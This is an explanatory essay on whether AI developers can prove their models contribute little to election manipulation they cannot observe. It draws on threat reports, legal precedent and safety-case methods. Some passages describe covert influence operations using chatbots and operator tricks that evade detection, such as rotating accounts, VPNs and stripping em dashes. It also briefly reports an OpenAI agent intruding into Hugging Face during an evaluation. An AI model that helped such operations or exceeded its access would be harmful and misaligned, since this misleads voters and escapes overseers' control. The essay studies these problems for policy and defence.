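# Proving that an AI model contributes little to societal harms its developer cannot observe

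## What would a developer have to show, and why can it not simply look?

A large language model is an AI system that writes text in response to a typed request, called a prompt. The company that trains the model, and usually also offers it to users, is its developer. For example, OpenAI is the developer of the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Most users do ordinary work with these models, but a few try to do harm. Some of that harm leaves traces in the developer's records. Much of it happens off-platform, in places where the developer keeps no records, such as a social network or a copy of a model running on someone else's computer.

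Attempts to manipulate elections mostly fall into the off-platform group. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Its staff might ask a chatbot for two hundred comments about a candidate, and the developer can log that request. Any effect the comments then have occurs on other companies' services and in voters' minds, so a developer that wants to show that its share of the damage is small has to make a claim about events it did not observe.

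### Harm without a claimant

Diffuse harm is harm spread thinly over many people, with many contributing causes and no single identifiable victim or event. It can be large yet invisible. Suppose a campaign raises each of a million voters' chance of switching sides by 0.1 percentage points. On average, a thousand more voters switch, enough to decide a close race. Yet none of the million has grounds for complaint, because each would almost certainly have voted the same way without the campaign.

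Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, treats voter manipulation as an example of societal harm, which is damage to an interest that society holds as a whole, beyond the sum of its members' interests. Such harm is hard to contest because of what Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem, in which people often do not notice that they were affected and could hardly prove the cause if they did. Those who do notice face the threshold problem, because the injury to each person is too small to justify a challenge. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, applies the term diffuse harm to people's exclusion from the benefits of AI, which "has no perpetrator and no single aggrieved person". Election manipulation also has no single aggrieved person, but it does have perpetrators, who try to stay hidden.

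Fraud is easier to count because a swindled person has lost a definite sum, usually finds out, and can report it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) cites a set of complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in which people over 60 made up nearly half of the complainants and bore 58% of the losses, or nearly $770 million. The same contrast appears in threat reports, in which developers publicly describe misuse they have found and stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia against Indonesian men, whose operators had ChatGPT write daily reports assigning each target an amount to extract. The scammers claimed in their own messages to take thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. But the money moved through bank transfers and digital wallets, so an investigator with the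 right powers could add it up. Nobody could compile a similar list for an election, with each voter's name, their opinion before and after, and the vote that changed.

Even with an exact total of fraud losses, an investigator would not know how much scammers would have stolen without ChatGPT, since romance scams are far older than AI. The investigator can still start from a total for fraud and argue about the developer's share of it, but no such total exists for election manipulation.

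### From prompt to vote

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the route from an AI model to societal harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. In their election example, the initial harm is that voters come to believe false things relevant to the election that they "otherwise would not" believe. The impact is an outcome that departs from what voters want, or a loss of trust in elections. Most of the difficulty is in establishing what voters would otherwise have believed, because that requires a comparison with something that did not happen. The paper adds that AI's causal role is often far more indirect and unpredictable than the causal links in smoking or climate change.

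Several steps separate the use of a model from a changed vote, and different organisations keep the records of each. The distribution platform (the social network, video site or news site where content reaches an audience) holds the records of the middle steps.

| Step | Who holds a record | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The developer, if the model runs on its service; otherwise only the person running the model | The user's true identity and purpose |
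| Model output | The same | What the user later rewrites, discards or posts |
| Posting | The distribution platform, which logs the account, the time and the text | Which model, if any, wrote the text |
| Exposure | The distribution platform; outsiders see a public view counter at best | Whether a real person read the post |
| Belief | Nobody routinely; researchers can survey samples of people | What changed a person's mind |
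| Vote | Election authorities, as totals; the secret ballot hides individual choices | Why anyone voted as they did |

A developer can sometimes follow a text some way down this chain. In the same February report, OpenAI described accounts linked to Rybar, a network on Telegram and X that praises Russia and criticises Ukraine. One user generated seven posts with a single prompt. OpenAI's investigators searched for the wording and found six of the posts on X, each on a different account. X counted more than 150,000 views for a post from an account with over 600,000 followers, and 57 for one from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the size of the account probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. That is about as far as anyone outside X could trace the posts, and it required an exact match of wording. View counts also don't measure how many readers, if any,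 changed their minds.

The platform X has the opposite problem, since it can see the accounts and their posts but not the prompts. OpenAI's investigators Nimmo and Flossman, quoted by CyberScoop, placed the developer in an "intermediate position" because operators mostly used its models after acquiring email addresses and social media accounts, and before publishing finished posts.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls a closely related split the observability gap. The paper is about AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions such as browsing websites or sending messages. The company that hosts the model sees the calls to it and the account that made them, while whoever the agent harms sees only its outward behaviour. Neither alone can connect the behaviour to the calls. The paper's example is a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company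 that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in an evaluation it was running. It became clear that OpenAI's agent was the intruder only when the two investigations connected.

Developers and platforms share leads with each other. A tip from Meta, the owner of Facebook, started OpenAI's investigation of a probably Russian account that wrote articles for African news sites. But a tip concerns a particular suspect and doesn't give either company the combined records needed to work out what share of all election content came from one model.

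Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing how, so the developer can no longer observe even what is at the top of the table. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, showed that small language models on ordinary hardware can produce coherent political messaging in the voice of an invented persona, and concluded that an influence operation can now run entirely on such equipment. When it does, only the operator has the prompts.

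How much these gaps matter depends on what an investigator wants to find out, and "attribution" can mean three separate findings. Actor attribution establishes who ran an operation. Model attribution establishes which AI model, if any, produced a piece of content. Effect attribution establishes how much of a change in the world a given cause produced. Establishing one often does little to establish the others. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, tied a group of X accounts to a Chinese operation by their behaviour, but identified no model, because none of the accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. For the Rybar posts, OpenAI had a likely actor and a model, but its evidence of effect went no further than a view count.

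### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

One case in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows these limits unusually well, because the company happened to see more than a developer normally would.

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked the chatbot to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister later that month. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user's plan had six parts:

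- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi;
- attack her stance on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents;
- use fake accounts and local internet users to generate pressure over the cost of living;
- accuse her of far-right leanings;
- stir up anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from China;
- spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

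ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped typing.

At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report described what was clearly the same campaign, now under way, with five of the six themes in place and the sixth, Inner Mongolia, dropped. The operation had supposedly asked Japanese influencers for support. It had also launched hashtags, one of which translates as "right-wing symbiont".

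That phrase was rare enough to search for, and OpenAI's investigators found a small number of posts using it from late October onward on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. It accompanied memes that tied Takaichi to the far right and contained complaints about tariffs. In November, a second version of the hashtag appeared with the same memes. It had the same meaning but was in more idiomatic Japanese. A YouTube channel created on 27 October used both versions, which suggested that the same people had corrected their wording. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. Four of one Pixiv user's five cartoons were listed as AI-generated, so another company's model presumably drew them.

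By 28 November, no version of the video on the YouTube channel had more than four views. The posts on X and Pixiv typically drew no reaction, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI judged that the campaign appeared to have had little impact, but warned that its evidence was probably incomplete. By the user's own account, platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so the investigators were searching what was left.

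Some coverage is too definite about what the operators used in place of ChatGPT. According to one of the user's monthly reports, provincial teams had tried out DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) attributed to OpenAI the view that the Takaichi campaign itself had likely run on locally hosted Chinese models. In its written report, OpenAI connected such models with the wider work of these units, and wrote of the Takaichi campaign only that it seemed to have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

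OpenAI could tell from its records of the planning attempt that a particular account had made a request and that the model had refused it. If the user had never returned, the company would have had no further records, and the refusal would have looked the same as a prevented harm. The user, an official, did return to use ChatGPT for paperwork, which is how the company learned that the refusal had not prevented the harm. Lyngaas, in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, compared this use of the chatbot to keeping a diary.

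OpenAI had similar luck in October 2026, when it exposed a Russian operation in Latin America whose staff had used ChatGPT to update their bosses, according to Huo (2026), *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Much of what the operation published appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk (2026), *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. But these discoveries depend on operators using the chatbot for office work, which more careful operators would avoid, and they do not show the detection rate, meaning the share of all real cases of misuse that the developer's investigators find.

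OpenAI could not have observed some other facts, however careless the user was. It could not see the deleted posts, any private messages to influencers, or prompts typed into models on the operators' own machines, and it could not tell which people, if any, accounted for the 108 views. OpenAI acknowledged that checking some of the user's claims would take evidence that only social media platforms have. Takaichi's later landslide election victory, which Axios mentions, rules out a decisive loss of support, but she could have lost some support and still won by a large margin.

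### Four claims that sound alike

A developer in this position might want to reassure the public by claiming that no harm occurred, that the operators did not use its model, that they used the model but it made little difference, or that its contribution lies below a stated limit. All four claims minimize the developer's role, but they need very different evidence.

To show that no harm occurred, the developer would have to account for everyone the campaign might have reached. It is very implausible that a YouTube video with four views had a large effect. But the claim also covers posts that platforms deleted before anyone counted their readers, and anything the influencers may have done. Finding no harm is informative only to the extent that someone looked where harm would have appeared.

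A developer cannot prove from its logs that the operators did not use its model, although a single matching post can prove that they did. The operators may have reworded the text or worked through accounts that nobody has discovered, and if the developer has released open-weight models, it has no logs for those copies. "Used" can also mean different things. In the Takaichi case, ChatGPT apparently wrote none of the posts and refused to help with the plan, yet the same user had it edit status reports on the wider programme of operations. Nobody knows whether those edits made the operations more effective.

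A developer that says its model "made little difference" is making a claim about marginal contribution, which is the harm that occurred minus the harm that would have occurred if the model had not been available. Nobody observed the second quantity, because the model was available. The Takaichi campaign comes closer than most cases to showing what happens without the model, since the operators went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. They therefore had a substitute, whether another model or their own staff, but it may not have been as good. They launched with an awkward Japanese hashtag and apparently had to replace it weeks later, a mistake that a stronger model might have prevented. Unless the developer also puts a number on "little," it can stand by the claim whatever the evidence shows.

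A stated limit is different because it specifies a quantity, a number and a level of confidence, so someone else can prove it wrong. The developer gives an upper bound, the largest value that the evidence leaves plausible at that level of confidence. In another invented example, a developer states with 95% confidence that its model wrote no more than 1 in 1,000 of the election posts that users of a certain social network viewed in the month before a vote. An auditor draws 10,000 of those views at random and finds that 40 were of posts the model wrote, or 4 in 1,000, so the claim fails. If the auditor had found only two, the claim would have passed a test it could have failed, and the other three claims allow no such test.

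The example assumes that the network opens its data and that the auditor can recognise the model's writing, and neither is easy to arrange. It also establishes a limit only on prevalence, the share of content that has a given property, which here is the share of views that went to the model's posts. To turn that into a limit on harm, the developer would also have to show a limit on how much one view can sway a voter. If it wanted to discount the harm that operators would have done anyway with another tool, it would need evidence about that too.

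## Should the burden of proof fall on the developer?

An auditor can test a stated limit on harm, but someone has to gather the evidence, and evidence about off-platform harm will often be inconclusive. The outcome then depends entirely on who carries the burden of proof. The developer can go on as before if its critics carry the burden, but has to restrict or withdraw its model if it carries the burden itself.

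In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose putting the burden on the developer. A company building high-risk AI would have to show regulators that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by the regulators. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. The paper lists eight categories of risk with a sample threshold for each. For example, the sample threshold for misinformation that leads to "a major threat to national security or democratic institutions" is 1 in 10,000.

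Arguments for placing the burden of proof on the developer rely mostly on precedent. American nuclear regulators, for instance, expect a reactor's designers to show that core damage would happen less than once in 10,000 years. But the comparison only helps if an AI developer is in a similar position to a reactor's operator. It would be if it creates the risk, holds the relevant information, profits from the activity and can reduce the risk at the least cost.

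Advocates of shifting the burden often also cite the size of the stakes. The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* begins from the possibility that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, a harm far greater than a few years' delay. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to the same danger. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing action when the harm could be serious and irreversible. Election manipulation can be serious, but voters usually get another election, so the argument for shifting the burden here has to rest mainly on the four premises.

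### The premises, applied to a harm out of sight

A reactor's operator creates the risk of a meltdown, whereas an AI developer supplies a tool to the people who create an influence operation. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) offers a way to grade responsibility in such cases. It traces an AI system's output back to human decisions about what to train the model to optimise, which data to use, how to deploy it, what to type into it, and how to supervise it afterwards. A person's responsibility grows with how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. By that measure, the official who planned the campaign against Sanae Takaichi carries far more blame than any developer. But developers publish reports about covert political use, so they can hardly call it unforeseeable. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form, in which the developer adds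 to a risk that others start. This supports asking the developer about its own contribution, but gives little reason to make it answer for the whole harm.

The information premise is the weakest, because a developer may know no more than its critics about the size of the harm. *Shifting the burden of proof* points out that developers have more money, expertise and access to models than independent auditors do. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that developers learn things earlier, and that some of what they know is hard to convey even when a law requires them to share it. These advantages apply to the model and how people use it, but not to what happens once a text leaves the developer's service.

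That suggests a burden that ends where the developer's records end, but the developer partly decides where that is. It chooses how long to keep its logs, whether to search public sites for its model's wording, and whether to release the model's files and give up logs altogether. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of lawsuits also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Yet some evidence about a model can come only from its developer, as when OpenAI matched six posts on X to one user's prompt. A burden of proof can encourage developers to look for such evidence, provided that a developer that hasn't looked is treated as having proved nothing. Ramakrishnan goes further and calls for regulation before release, in which government bodies or neutral experts make sure that developers investigate properly.

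The profit premise also applies differently here. A covert operator pays the same subscription as anyone else, or uses a free account, so the developer earns almost nothing from the misuse itself. It does earn from offering a general-purpose tool to almost anyone who asks (Hilbert puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million), and misuse is one result of offering it so widely. This is a decent reason to make developers pay for measurement, but a poor reason to suppose that they can do it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law to stricter rules partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity has for people who don't own the company. A burden of proof heavy enough to remove the tool would also remove its benefits to those people.

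The developer can reduce the risk more easily than anyone else in some cases but not in others. Refusing to plan the Takaichi campaign took OpenAI almost no effort, but the operators went ahead anyway, and the platforms that removed their accounts probably did more to limit the campaign. If an operation depended on one unusually fluent model to pass as local, however, the developer might be the only party able to stop it. Nobody has the figures to determine which kind of case is more common.

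### Four objections

A law that literally required developers to prove a general-purpose model safe would stop every release, because nobody knows how to prove that. *Shifting the burden of proof* concedes that researchers have no concrete answer yet about what evidence would be enough, and recommends caution until they do. Wasil and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only that the risk be below a threshold, a much weaker demand, but this works only if someone can measure the risk. Their sample threshold for misinformation gives no time period and no test of what counts as a major threat to democratic institutions. A regulator enforcing it as written would have to block every release or accept a long document that proved something narrower.

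Critics also say that nobody can prove a negative, but engineers routinely do something close to it by showing that a failure is rarer than a stated rate. An international standard for electronic safety systems, which Wasil and colleagues cite, sets a limit of 1 in 10 million, not zero, even for its rarest class of failures, which it labels "incredible". Engineers can reach such figures by testing components and calculating how faults combine, but an election has no components with known failure rates. A developer can still search a defined place with a method whose detection rate it has measured. If it finds nothing, it can rule out a contribution above a certain size.

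The objection about political speech is harder to answer, because a developer that has to prove its model plays little part in election manipulation can easily improve its figures by refusing political requests. Suppose users make 10 million political requests in a month, and 1,000 of them come from covert operations. A filter that catches 90% of the covert requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 900 covert requests and about 100,000 lawful ones, or about 111 lawful requests for each covert one. Volunteers, small campaigns and people writing in a second language would lose the most, since they have the least help from elsewhere.

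American courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. Hilbert reports that one judge, in a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, was not prepared to treat the output as speech "at this stage", while others hold that the constitution fully protects it, partly because listeners have a right to receive it. A regulator can give developers less reason to refuse an honest pamphlet by setting a threshold on covert operations instead of on political text. Threat reports identify such operations largely by deceptive behaviour, such as one person posing as many. But the developer must still judge from a prompt whether a request is for an honest pamphlet or a covert operation, and its filter will still make errors.

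Open-weight developers could never meet the burden of proof, because they can't see how people use their models. They could test a model before release, compare it with models that anyone can already download, and sample public content afterwards, but none of this would replace usage records. Hilbert suggests that, with adequate warnings, responsibility for an open model could move to whoever deploys and uses it. That is reasonable when the user is a hospital or a bank, but the user in an influence operation is hiding, so the burden would fall on someone no court can find. A full exemption would also reward developers for releasing the weights, the one design choice that guarantees there will be no evidence of how the model is used.

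### Zero, or small enough

Each of these objections is stronger the closer the permitted risk is to zero. The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress enacted in 1958, set a zero standard for food additives. It forbids regulators to approve any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. The rule is clear, and it spares regulators from arguing about how much cancer risk is acceptable. But as laboratories became able to detect smaller traces, the rule came to prohibit substances whose risk was negligible. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" that they would cause no harm.

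A zero standard would work worse for election manipulation. OpenAI would fail it because of its six matching posts, and any other large developer that found something similar would fail too. Only companies that hadn't looked, or had no logs to search, would pass.

Under a threshold standard, a developer can report what it finds and still pass, but it is hard to choose which quantity to limit. American nuclear regulation, as Wasil and colleagues describe it, partly uses a relative measure, under which the risk of death from reactor accidents should stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. The equivalent for elections would limit a developer's contribution to a small fraction of the manipulation that goes on anyway. This limit is appealing because it can be set without deciding how much manipulation a democracy can tolerate, but applying it requires the missing total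 for manipulation from all sources.

### How courts have shifted the burden

Judges have faced a version of this problem before, in cases where a victim could prove an injury but not which of several parties had caused it. In 1945 Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men when both fired at a bird in his direction. A pellet hit him in the eye, and it could have come from either gun. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held both men liable for all the damage unless one could clear himself. Otherwise, the court reasoned, "if one can escape the other may also", and the victim would get nothing.

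The reasoning in Summers applies well to developers that blame one another, but the facts differ. In Summers, the injury was definite, and one of only two suspects, both of them careless, had certainly fired the shot. For harm to an election, the list of suspects is open-ended and includes people who use no AI, and a developer may have taken every reasonable precaution.

The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved many more possible culprits. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell alleged that it had given her a tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug from an identical formula, and nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken. Only five of the makers were before the court, and quite possibly none of them had supplied the pills, so the judges would not apply the hunting rule unchanged.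 Instead, they created market-share liability. Once a victim had sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each maker would pay a fraction of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could show that it had not made the pills the victim's mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

The companies objected that they knew no more than Sindell did about whose pills she had been exposed to. The majority accepted this and shifted the burden anyway, so in at least one important case a court did not rely on the premise that the defendant has better information. Its reasons were closer to the other three. It argued that negligent makers should bear the cost rather than an innocent victim, that they could insure against it and spread it over their customers, and that they were best placed to find defects.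 The majority also observed that selling a drug whose effects took years to appear had helped to make proof unavailable. This is very close to the complaint that a developer who releases a model's files then has no records of its use.

Justice Richardson, dissenting, thought the new rule settled the outcome in advance, since defendants were "no more capable of disproving factual causation than plaintiffs are of proving it". This objection is serious for harm that a developer can't see. A DES maker could at least check its sales records and find that it had not been in business that year, but a developer has no comparably simple way to show that none of its model's text reached a voter.

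Market-share liability also requires the products to be interchangeable. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, found that courts had enforced this requirement so strictly that they applied the doctrine to very few products. They have not relaxed it since. In 2025 a federal court in California refused to apply the doctrine to corner guards for shelving, according to Reed Smith's *The continuing demise of market share liability*. AI models differ in fluency, price, and how readily they refuse requests. A developer's share of ordinary customers may have little to do with its share of covert operators, and a company with strict safeguards would pay as much per customer as one with none.

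Hilbert looks instead to Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, in which each contributor is liable for its share and has to show if that share is smaller than claimed. Courts can go further and make one company pay for an entire site unless it proves the harm can reasonably be divided. For AI, the useful part is the incentive to keep records, because a company that knows exactly what it dumped can limit its bill. However, a waste site has a location, a list of firms that sent waste there, and soil that an inspector can test. It is unclear whether anyone could measure developers' shares of election content in a comparable way, and answering that would take pollution science as much as law.

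In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a burden-shifting rule for AI in its AI Liability Directive. Under Article 4, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains, courts would have presumed causation once a claimant had shown the other elements of the claim, though the defendant could have rebutted the presumption. Courts could also have ordered companies to hand over technical documents if the claim was plausible. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* dates the formal withdrawal to October 2025, and the law firm Wiggin reports that the proposal was withdrawn because nobody expected an agreement.

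Even if the directive had passed, its presumption would have covered the wrong causal link for election manipulation. According to Wiggin, it linked the defendant's fault to the AI system's output. A claimant could have used it to argue that poor safeguards led the model to write a set of deceptive posts, but would still have had to prove that the posts changed anything, which nobody can observe. The disclosure orders were probably the more useful half of the proposal, since they applied to records that do exist.

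All four rules also depend on identifiable damage, such as an injured eye or contaminated soil. In election manipulation, people dispute whether any damage occurred, and no rule for dividing blame can settle that.

### Producing evidence and persuading a judge

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. A party with the duty to produce evidence loses the point immediately if it offers none. A party with the duty to persuade loses if the judge is still undecided after hearing everything. In *Summers v. Tice* the court quoted an earlier ruling about a patient injured while unconscious on an operating table. That ruling placed "the duty of producing evidence" on the medical staff because they had practical access to the evidence and the patient did not.

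Developers are well suited to a duty to produce evidence. This evidence can include usage records, the results of investigations, and tests of how often those investigations miss known cases. The duty doesn't amount to a ban, because it doesn't require developers to prove what they can't know. It also keeps them from benefiting by not looking for harms.

It is fair to make a developer persuade a regulator of facts about its own service, such as how many accounts it closed for covert political work. But whichever side had to persuade the regulator about changed votes would nearly always lose, as Richardson feared developers would. A reasonable compromise is to make developers prove what they choose to assert, such as an advertised claim that their effect on elections is negligible. A developer that makes no such claim should still have to produce its records, but should have to meet thresholds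 only on things that somebody can measure.

### Building a safety case for an election

For a developer that accepts some of the burden of proof, the method usually proposed is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use them. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, and say reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Their paper concentrates on catastrophes, but they note that a safety case may also need to cover "the diffuse effects of widespread use". The example below is invented.

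| Part | What it has to state | Invented example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The outcome that counts as safe enough | In the month before the vote, covert posts written by the model receive at most 1 in 1,000 views of election posts on three named networks |
| Argument | Why the evidence shows that the developer has met the objective | A search of the three networks found few such posts and would have found most of them |
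| Evidence | The observations, and how the developer obtained them | Random samples of views, usage records, and tests of the search on planted posts |
| Scope | The conditions under which the case holds | One version of the model, on the developer's own service, until its next release |

Reviewers should scrutinize the objective and the scope most closely. The objective in the example limits views, which are only a stand-in for harm. The scope excludes copies running elsewhere, so a developer could meet the objective while an open-weight version of the same model caused most of the harm.

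The argument can take several forms. Two that Buhl and colleagues list, that the model is trustworthy and that other AI systems have judged it safe, deal with a model that might cause harm on its own initiative. They help little when a human operator has bad intentions, since a model that follows instructions will polish a propagandist's comments as readily as a student's essay. The remaining arguments concern what the model can do, what the safeguards stop, what society can withstand and what harm would have happened without the model.

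Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to argue that the model is incapable of causing the harm. The developer identifies a dangerous ability, sets a limit and shows by testing that the model falls below it. This may work for biological weapons, which require specialised knowledge. But writing political comments requires no ability that an ordinary writing assistant lacks, and Olejnik found that even small models on ordinary hardware can do it convincingly. A developer could still claim that its model can't build an audience, which was the scarcer resource in the Rybar case, but operators who already have an audience don't need the model for that.

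**Safeguards stop misuse.** *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how to quantify this argument. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Hired testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many hours each success takes, adding time for every account it would have banned. The developer then estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of work, and how much work attackers are willing to do. It combines these estimates into a level of risk and subtracts the risk that would exist without its model, which leaves the increase it is responsible for. Testing continues after release so that the developer can correct a weakness before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. In the worked example, it allows itself a month to do this.

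Nearly every step of the method is harder to apply to elections. The method assumes that the people misusing the model are novices with less than $30,000, whereas the Takaichi campaign had official backing and a staff. It requires a set of recognisably harmful requests, but a request to make a comment sound more natural looks harmless unless one knows that the same person will post it from fifty accounts. It also requires a definition of success, which is much less clear for a hashtag than for a computer virus. Testers can measure how long it takes to get forbidden text out of the model, but an operator who never asks for forbidden text spends no time getting round the safeguards.

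The method does show, in the developer's favour, that a person needs only a few minutes to write a political comment, so a safeguard that adds a few minutes to each one could remove most of the advantage of using the model. But switching to a different model may take even less time.

**Society can absorb the harm.** Platforms delete fake accounts, journalists expose operations and most voters have firm opinions, so a developer might argue that society can cope with its model's misuse. Clymer and colleagues mention a related argument, that open-weight models make up for their dangers by strengthening society's defences, but leave it out of their analysis. The Takaichi campaign gives the developer's argument some support, since the remaining posts attracted hardly any views. But other organisations hold the evidence and bear the costs, and a platform could cut its moderation staff next month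 without telling the developer. The capacity to absorb harm also varies with the election, since a thousand switched votes could change the result of a close race but not a landslide. Ten developers would also be counting the same defence ten times if each relied on the same moderators to catch its model's output.

### Everyone can point to everyone else

This double counting is worst in the fourth argument, that the developer's marginal contribution is small. It is the most natural argument for a developer to make, because influence operations are older than chatbots and operators have many models to choose from. Marginal contribution is also the right thing to measure for some purposes. For example, whether withdrawing a company's model would protect an election depends on what operators would use instead. The subtraction in Clymer and colleagues' method makes the same comparison.

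But every other developer can make the same subtraction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten companies offer equally good models, and that covert operators cause 100 units of harm with the models but would cause 20 without any. If one company withdraws, its operators switch to the other nine models and the harm stays at 100, so that company's marginal contribution is 100 − 100 = 0. The same calculation gives zero for each of the ten companies, yet their models together account for 100 − 20 = 80 units. Each company's claim about itself is true, but anyone who adds the claims together will wrongly conclude that AI contributed nothing to the harm.

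The two hunters could not quite have argued that the injury would have happened anyway, since only one of them had hit the eye. But the court in *Summers v. Tice* also cited a rule for cases in which two forces are at work and either would have been enough to cause the harm. A jury may then treat a careless person's act as a substantial factor in the harm even though the harm would have happened without it. The law has long recognised that "it would have happened anyway" is a bad defence when two people can both use it. The rule assumes carelessness, so it would not make a developer liable if it had taken proper precautions. But because of the rule, a marginal contribution of zero can't settle the question of responsibility by itself.

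The argument can also be abused gradually. Suppose a regulator allows any new model that adds no more than 2 units of harm to the existing level, and each new model adds 1. Every release passes, but after thirty releases harm has risen by 30 units, because the regulator judged each model against a level that already included the harm from earlier ones. A company that wants a favourable result can therefore wait for a competitor to release first.

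A regulator can block both moves by fixing the background. It could require every developer to measure from the same date, or from a world without any of the models, and to report the joint contribution of all comparable models alongside its own. Subtraction alone can't divide that joint figure among the developers, as the ten zeros show.

A developer should also have to show that operators can get a substitute model, do use it and achieve as much with it. The existence of other models is not evidence of this. A replacement may be worse, as the awkward hashtag in the Takaichi campaign illustrates, and the difference in quality is part of the original model's marginal contribution. Useful evidence would include what operators did after a refusal or a ban, how long they took to resume, and how their later work compared with the earlier work.

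A well-supported claim of this kind can become false even if the developer changes nothing. In the invented example, if the other nine companies introduced effective safeguards, operators would come to depend on the tenth model. Withdrawing it would then cut the harm from 100 units to 20, so its marginal contribution would have risen from zero to 80 units.

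## What can a developer learn from its own usage records?

A developer with a duty to produce evidence would start with its own logs. These contain the prompts and the model's answers, and can also include the time of each request, the account and technical details such as the network address. An investigator can use them to learn what an operator asked for, and often a good deal about who the operator was.

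The public sees this material mainly through threat reports. OpenAI published several in 2026, and Anthropic published one in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes nine case studies of influence operations.

### How investigators find an operation

A developer usually starts searching its usage records with automated flags. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to check users' requests and Claude's answers for signs of harm, with answers checked before or after delivery. This works best when the request itself is harmful. Most requests from an influence operation look innocent, so the useful signs are in how the operator asks. One user in Kenya had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised a minister for stopping a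 rise in electricity prices. But the same user used the same routine to advertise Kenyan shops, so a classifier that catches this kind of request will also catch a lot of marketing.

Investigators then group accounts that seem to belong together. They can look for shared network addresses, similar working hours or repeated wording. Anthropic found operators reusing instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts with a program named "fake_news_3.py". The program asked for 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, a fixed format that is easy to recognise across accounts.

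The grouping matters because the number of accounts is a poor measure of an operation's size. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used a single Claude account to supply about 70 fake news sites. If a developer published only the number of accounts it had banned, the Bangladeshi operation would look 29 times as large as the French one.

After that, people do most of the investigating, much of it outside the logs. When a ChatGPT user wrote articles that African news sites published under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", OpenAI's investigators searched Norway's national research register and the library of the university that had supposedly awarded Godsin a doctorate, and found no trace of him. A photograph said to be of Godsin also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Other operators reveal who they are. Staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location from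 Anthropic with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but then told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were.

Investigators also search public sites for the model's exact wording, as OpenAI did with the Rybar posts. A match is strong evidence that somebody published the text, but the lack of one means little, because small edits can prevent a match. In a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, OpenAI found an article almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but someone had removed the em dashes, which many readers treat as a sign of AI writing. Anthropic searched for a text that a former editor at the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova had produced with Claude and found only one exact match, a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. Counting only exact matches would have missed the slightly altered headlines on the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti and the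 other outlets that republished the agency's article.

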